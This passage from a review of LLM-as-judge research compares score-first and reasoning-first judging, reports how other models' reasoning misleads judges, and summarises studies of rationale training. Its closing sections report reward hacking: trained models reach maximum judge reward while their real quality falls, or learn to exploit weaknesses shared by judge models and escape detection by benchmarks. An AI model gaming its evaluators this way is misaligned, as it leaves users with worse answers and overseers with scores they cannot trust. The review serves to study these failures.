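The paper's main text proposes that answering yes or no first helps a model work out the update's effect, while an appendix proposes that the model chooses a label to fit the answer it has just given, as in post-hoc rationalisation. The appendix's explanation fits Gemma-4-31B, which had usually revised its answer correctly just before giving the label. It does not fit Qwen3-32B, which correctly labelled 80% of contrary updates as weakening but revised its answer correctly after only 31% of them. For at least about half of these updates, it gave the right label after a wrong answer. In ordinary English, an update can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so Qwen3-32B may have treated the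 answer and label as consistent.

A wrong label could skew the verdict that follows it, which might explain why most gaps grew. But Gemma-4-31B's labels became far less accurate while its gap stayed the same, so wrong labels do not always skew the verdict.

### Judges who see another model's reasoning

A judge may also read reasoning that someone else wrote. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide whether an answer was correct, with or without seeing the reasoning that led to it. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own and replied only "certain", which counted as passing the answer, or "uncertain".

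The table covers 500 answers by Qwen3-8B and 500 by DeepSeek-V3.1 to short factual questions. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong or right answers. In each cell, the first number is for judges who saw only the answer, and the second is for judges who also saw the reasoning.

| Judge | Answers by | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed |
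|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23%, 91% | 74%, 98% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17%, 87% | 94%, 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18%, 94% | 78%, 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12%, 63% | 92%, 78% |

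Qwen3-8B's reasoning persuaded the weak judge to pass most of the wrong answers. The stronger judges did not become more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, catching most of the errors it had previously missed but also rejecting 44% of the right answers, up from 9%.

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, itself a strong model, misled even the strong judges. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong. All these judges are well behind current ones, and the study does not show whether newer judges would resist better.

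On school maths problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning. But 94% of the answers were right, so passing every answer would have done almost as well. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when it saw the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. In this set of factual answers, 44.8% were right.

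| Judge | Passed with original reasoning | Statements at the start | Statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The inserted statements did not change any answer, so they should have had little effect on the judges' verdicts. Incoherent reasoning may justify some extra rejections, but DeepSeek-V3.1 ended up rejecting almost every right answer. The strong judges therefore rejected answers partly because of the quality of the prose, which can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

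The Qwen3 models showed no clear extra favouritism towards their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrongly passed answers in 30.8% of all cases when it answered factual questions and then judged itself, and in 30.9% when it acted as a separate judge of the same answers and reasoning.

### When a rationale carries evidence

Reasoning is useful to a judge if it helps the judge pass right answers more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass measures this:

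likelihood ratio = share of right answers passed / share of wrong answers passed

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised this ratio from 3.2 to 7.4, while DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning lowered it from 7.9 to 1.2. If half the answers are right, an answer that passes has an 88% chance of being right at a ratio of 7.4, but only a 55% chance at 1.2. Qwen3-8B's reasoning therefore helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, but DeepSeek-V3.1's mostly persuaded it to pass answers whether or not they were right.

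A judge's rationale adds no outside information, so it can improve a verdict only by making better use of what the judge already has. This is most plausible when the judge can check each step against a rule, a calculation or a quotation. Qwen3-32B's improvement on the default rules fits this description. When the judge relies on memory or taste, it can usually find something to support the answer it was already likely to give, and the rationale may then pass on the effect of a label or a mistaken belief.

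A biased judge can choose accurate quotations that support only one side, so requiring quotations is not a complete safeguard. Researchers could test for this by extending the evidence-first protocol so that one group of judges sees the labels while writing notes and another sees them only after the notes are fixed. If the labels influenced verdicts only in the first group, the bias would have entered through the choice of evidence, and hiding the labels until the notes were complete would remove it.

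## Formats used in training

Most of the experiments so far changed only the prompt of a finished model. Training raises two more questions: whether the examples used to train a judge should put the score or the rationale first, and which format a judge should use when its scores serve as rewards for training another model. The best format may not be the same for both, because a judge that rates existing answers accurately can still be easy for the model being trained to exploit.

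### Learning from explanations

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer shows a model example outputs and adjusts its internal weights to make those outputs more probable. If each example contains an input x, a score s and a rationale r, training minimises one of two sums:

- Score first: −log p(s | x) − log p(r | x, s)
- Rationale first: −log p(r | x) − log p(s | x, r)

During training, an explanation that follows one score can affect later scores, because training on the score and on the explanation adjusts the same weights. For example, learning to explain one essay's grade may change how the model grades the next. Users can still stop the trained model right after the score, so they get this benefit without generating the explanation.

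*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2025) tested both orders on about 13,000 school essays with human grades for qualities such as content and organisation. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each essay with its grades and wrote one sentence to justify each grade. The researchers then trained T5-large, which has only 770 million parameters, on the grades and sentences. The table shows its agreement with the human grades (quadratic weighted kappa).

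| Training format | Average over qualities | Average over essay topics |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.664 | 0.683 |
| Rationale, then score | 0.682 | 0.706 |
| Score, then rationale | 0.711 | 0.729 |

Score-first training did better than rationale-first training on all 11 qualities and all eight topics. The gap was largest for "voice" (0.623 versus 0.524), which people had graded in only 723 essays.

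The benefit of rationales looks smaller against a stronger baseline. An earlier system that wrote all of an essay's grades in one sequence, without rationales, reached agreement of 0.700 and 0.718. When Do and colleagues had their model write every grade and rationale in one output, agreement fell to about 0.45 to 0.50 on the only data split they tried. This fits the earlier concern that an explanation for one score can disturb the scores after it.

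Do and colleagues argue that writing the score first gives the model a definite decision to justify in its explanation. They suggest that a model that explains first may write explanations that don't match a suitable grade, and that its scores then vary more. Having a decision to justify can account for better explanations but not better scores, since the score is already fixed. Mismatched explanations could account for the difference in scores, because a small model that reasons first grades the essay after reading its own, possibly poor, rationale.

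### Rationales written from known answers

Llama already had the grades when it wrote the rationales, which probably made this problem worse. For an essay graded 2 out of 6 for organisation, it wrote that the essay lacked a clear structure. A model trained to write such sentences before the score has to choose between "lacks" and "shows", so it makes much of the judgement in its opening words, which distinguish fewer levels of quality than the grades do.

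Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, call this a mismatch between training and use. The teacher samples its reasoning from p(r | x, s), but the student has to sample from p(r | x). They studied reasoning for general chat answers, where s is the whole answer rather than a score.

They used three measures of how much a teacher's reasoning depended on the answer: how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, how much seeing the answer reduced the teacher's uncertainty about each next token on average, and how much easier the reasoning made the answer to predict. The table gives the results on the paper's common scale, where lower numbers mean less dependence.

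| Instructions to the teacher | Shared words | Effect on each token | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but increased the answer's effect on each token. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it.

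The proposed remedy is an outline of abstract steps, each with a label such as "plan", "infer" or "evaluate" and a short description that leaves out specific results. For example, a step might be described as "calculate the ratio" without giving the ratio. The teacher then writes the full reasoning from this outline. The teacher's input still includes the answer, so the outline reduces the reasoning's dependence on the answer but doesn't remove it.

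Student models trained on this reasoning did better. Qwen3-8B's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat requests, was 50.8 with ordinary explanations, 51.5 with hidden answers and 56.3 with outlines. It reached 59.5 when the researchers also trained the teacher to write from outlines. But all this training made the model much worse at mathematics. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 with ordinary explanations and to 44.2 with the best version of the remedy. The training data contained little comparable mathematics, so the mismatch may explain only part of the loss.

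Another of their comparisons suggests that the mismatch itself lowers performance only slightly on chat requests. With a smaller training set, the ArenaHard score was 44.0 after training on ordinary explanations of known answers and 45.2 after training on reasoning that the teacher wrote without seeing an answer. With a different teacher, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8.

Writing the rationale first can do more harm when a model predicts labels. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), training a model to write a rationale before its prediction made the predictions worse. Putting the label before the same rationale restored accuracy, so the text itself did not cause the drop. The retail model that Kraisingkorn and colleagues trained on rationales written from known outcomes also ranked customers much worse when it wrote a rationale first.

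Score-first training avoids the mismatch, because the rationale follows a score both in training and in use. These comparisons do not show that the mismatch caused the losses, since a rationale-first model also bases its score on its own rationale, including any mistakes. An experiment could isolate the mismatch by comparing two rationale-first scorers, one trained on reasoning written from the score and the other on reasoning written without it. Order can matter even without such training. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), GPT-4 mostly labelled documents more accurately when it gave the label before the evidence, while order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

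### Training on meaningless text

Explanations might help training for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Each target rating was the average of 12 ratings by other models. Adding explanations to the training scores reduced the model's test loss on the scores for all three qualities on each of six datasets.

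They then replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the average squared error for naturalness over seven test sets, after one pass through the training data.

| Text added to each training score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 |
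| The real explanation | 0.0124 |

Random dictionary words gave about a fifth of the benefit of real explanations, and relevant words in random order gave about half. Shah and colleagues attribute the effect of random words to *regularisation*, keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Models trained on scores alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not. The extra words may work by taking up most of each example, so the score contributes less to each adjustment of the weights.

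One of the seven test sets consisted of 500 conversations that people had rated. On this set, explanations reduced the error from 0.0175 to 0.0117 for naturalness and from 0.0205 to 0.0152 for staying on topic, but only from 0.0151 to 0.0147 for comprehensiveness. The benefit measured against other models' ratings may therefore not always hold for human ratings.

Rationales with shuffled words did even better in an older study of answer order. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with rationales from a larger model. The table averages their accuracy over three datasets.

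| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 36.4% | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 70.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% |

When the rationale came after the answer, a shuffled one worked almost as well as a coherent one. The models could not have learned to reason from shuffled text, so the benefit must have come from the words themselves. Putting the shuffled rationale before the answer severely hurt performance, because the model had to produce nonsense before answering.

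Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each question's own rationale, while Shah and colleagues drew words from many explanations and lost about half the benefit. This suggests that the useful words are those that connect a particular input with its label. In line with this, Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words from each rationale, placed after the answer, worked about as well as the whole text.

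Experiments on score-first training still lack some controls. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, reports finding no experiment that followed the label with a meaningless sentence of matched length or a reason taken from another item.

### Reasoning that came before the score

Reasoning-first training can work well when the teacher model reasoned before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the non-reasoning judges only on its verdicts and the reasoning judges on its reasoning as well, then trained the reasoning judges further with rewards for matching its verdicts.

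When choosing the better of two answers, Qwen3-8B judges matched the stronger judge's choice 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without it. When the 8B judge scored single answers, its agreement with the stronger judge (Krippendorff's alpha) rose with the length of its reasoning, from 0.799 with about 43 tokens to 0.860 with 200 and 0.893 with 982. A 14B judge without reasoning reached 0.878.

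These results need not conflict with the essay study, because T5-large learned one-sentence justifications of known grades, while the Qwen3 judges learned much longer reasoning that had led to a verdict. The Qwen3 comparison favours reasoning in one respect, because the judges were scored against the verdicts of the same model whose reasoning they had copied. Their agreement with people could be different.

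### Judges that supply rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge gives each one a reward. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The method in the next two studies compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A judge that marks every answer one point too low therefore gives the same training signal as a fair one. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same reward, there is no signal. The result of training depends on how the judge ranks and spaces the answers to the same question, and on whether the model can earn rewards without answering better.

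Zhang, Li and colleagues compared three judging formats in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, such as mentioning a certain side effect. The judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained two small models with each of two judges, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results on four test sets. The table gives the average grade across those sets, out of 1.

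| Trained model | Judge | Reasoning-first | Score-only | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.420 |

Score-first judging produced the best model in 12 of the 16 combinations of model, judge and test set, including two ties. Many of the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs. The gap between score-first and reasoning-first exceeds the sum of their standard deviations in only six of the 16 cases. Five of those favour score-first, all with the small Qwen judge, and the sixth favours reasoning-first, with GPT-OSS-20B.

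Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can distort a weak judge's verdict. This could explain the difference between the judges, but so could GPT-OSS-20B's native reasoning, which may make the visible order matter less to it. The paper does not state the reasoning setting for this judge during training. It reports turning thinking off only in separate experiments, which used judges to select or revise finished answers.

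With a larger trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, score-first judging beat reasoning-first on three of four test sets, by 0.001 to 0.009. It lost by 0.035 on the fourth, so its average was slightly lower.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Zhang and colleagues also measured how accurately the judges assessed a fixed set of answers. The score-first format had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Compared with reasoning-first, it correctly identified more of the criteria that answers met but missed more of the failures. The judge had become more likely to mark criteria as met, which alone can raise accuracy. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, one of which also graded the trained models, so errors shared by these models could affect both results.

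Early in training, the small Qwen judge gave two answers to the same question equal rewards more often when it scored first than when it reasoned first (for instance, 43.7% against 36.3% of pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B on medicine). The advantage of scoring first with this judge therefore did not come from finer distinctions between answers. Some of the extra distinctions it made after reasoning may have been noise.

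Ties also seemed to matter little when GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers. In that format, 69% of pairs tied, about twice as many as in the other formats, yet the trained model scored about the same on both medical test sets.

A more accurate judge did not always give a better training reward. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, but the models trained with its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

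### High scores without better answers

Liu and colleagues found an even larger difference between judging fixed answers and supplying rewards. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on rewards from their Qwen3 judges, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results from 0 to 9. Each reward was the mean of the judge's score distribution, which is usually the best way to obtain a score from a judge that doesn't reason first.

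Most of the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. GPT-OSS-120B's scores for their answers rose at first and then fell sharply. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn rewards in ways the developer did not intend. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When models were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, most steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B judge, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

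The researchers read more than 100 of the answers and found that the model had achieved these gains by learning to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of doing what users asked. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 had the same kind of weakness, so neither a stronger judge nor a separate benchmark revealed the problem.

A judge's agreement on fixed answers did not predict how well models trained with it would score under GPT-OSS-120B. The 4B reasoning judge had an alpha of 0.859, slightly below the 14B non-reasoning judge's 0.878, but the model trained with it scored far higher. Another 4B judge, which learned to reason through rewards alone and did not copy GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, had an alpha of 0.851, yet models trained with it scored badly. The first 4B judge may have copied GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that answers that fooled the small judge also fooled the large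 one.

The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the medical and scientific answers in Zhang and colleagues' study. Checking specific criteria one at a time is probably harder to exploit than giving one overall score, but human ratings would better test whether score-first judging led to better answers.
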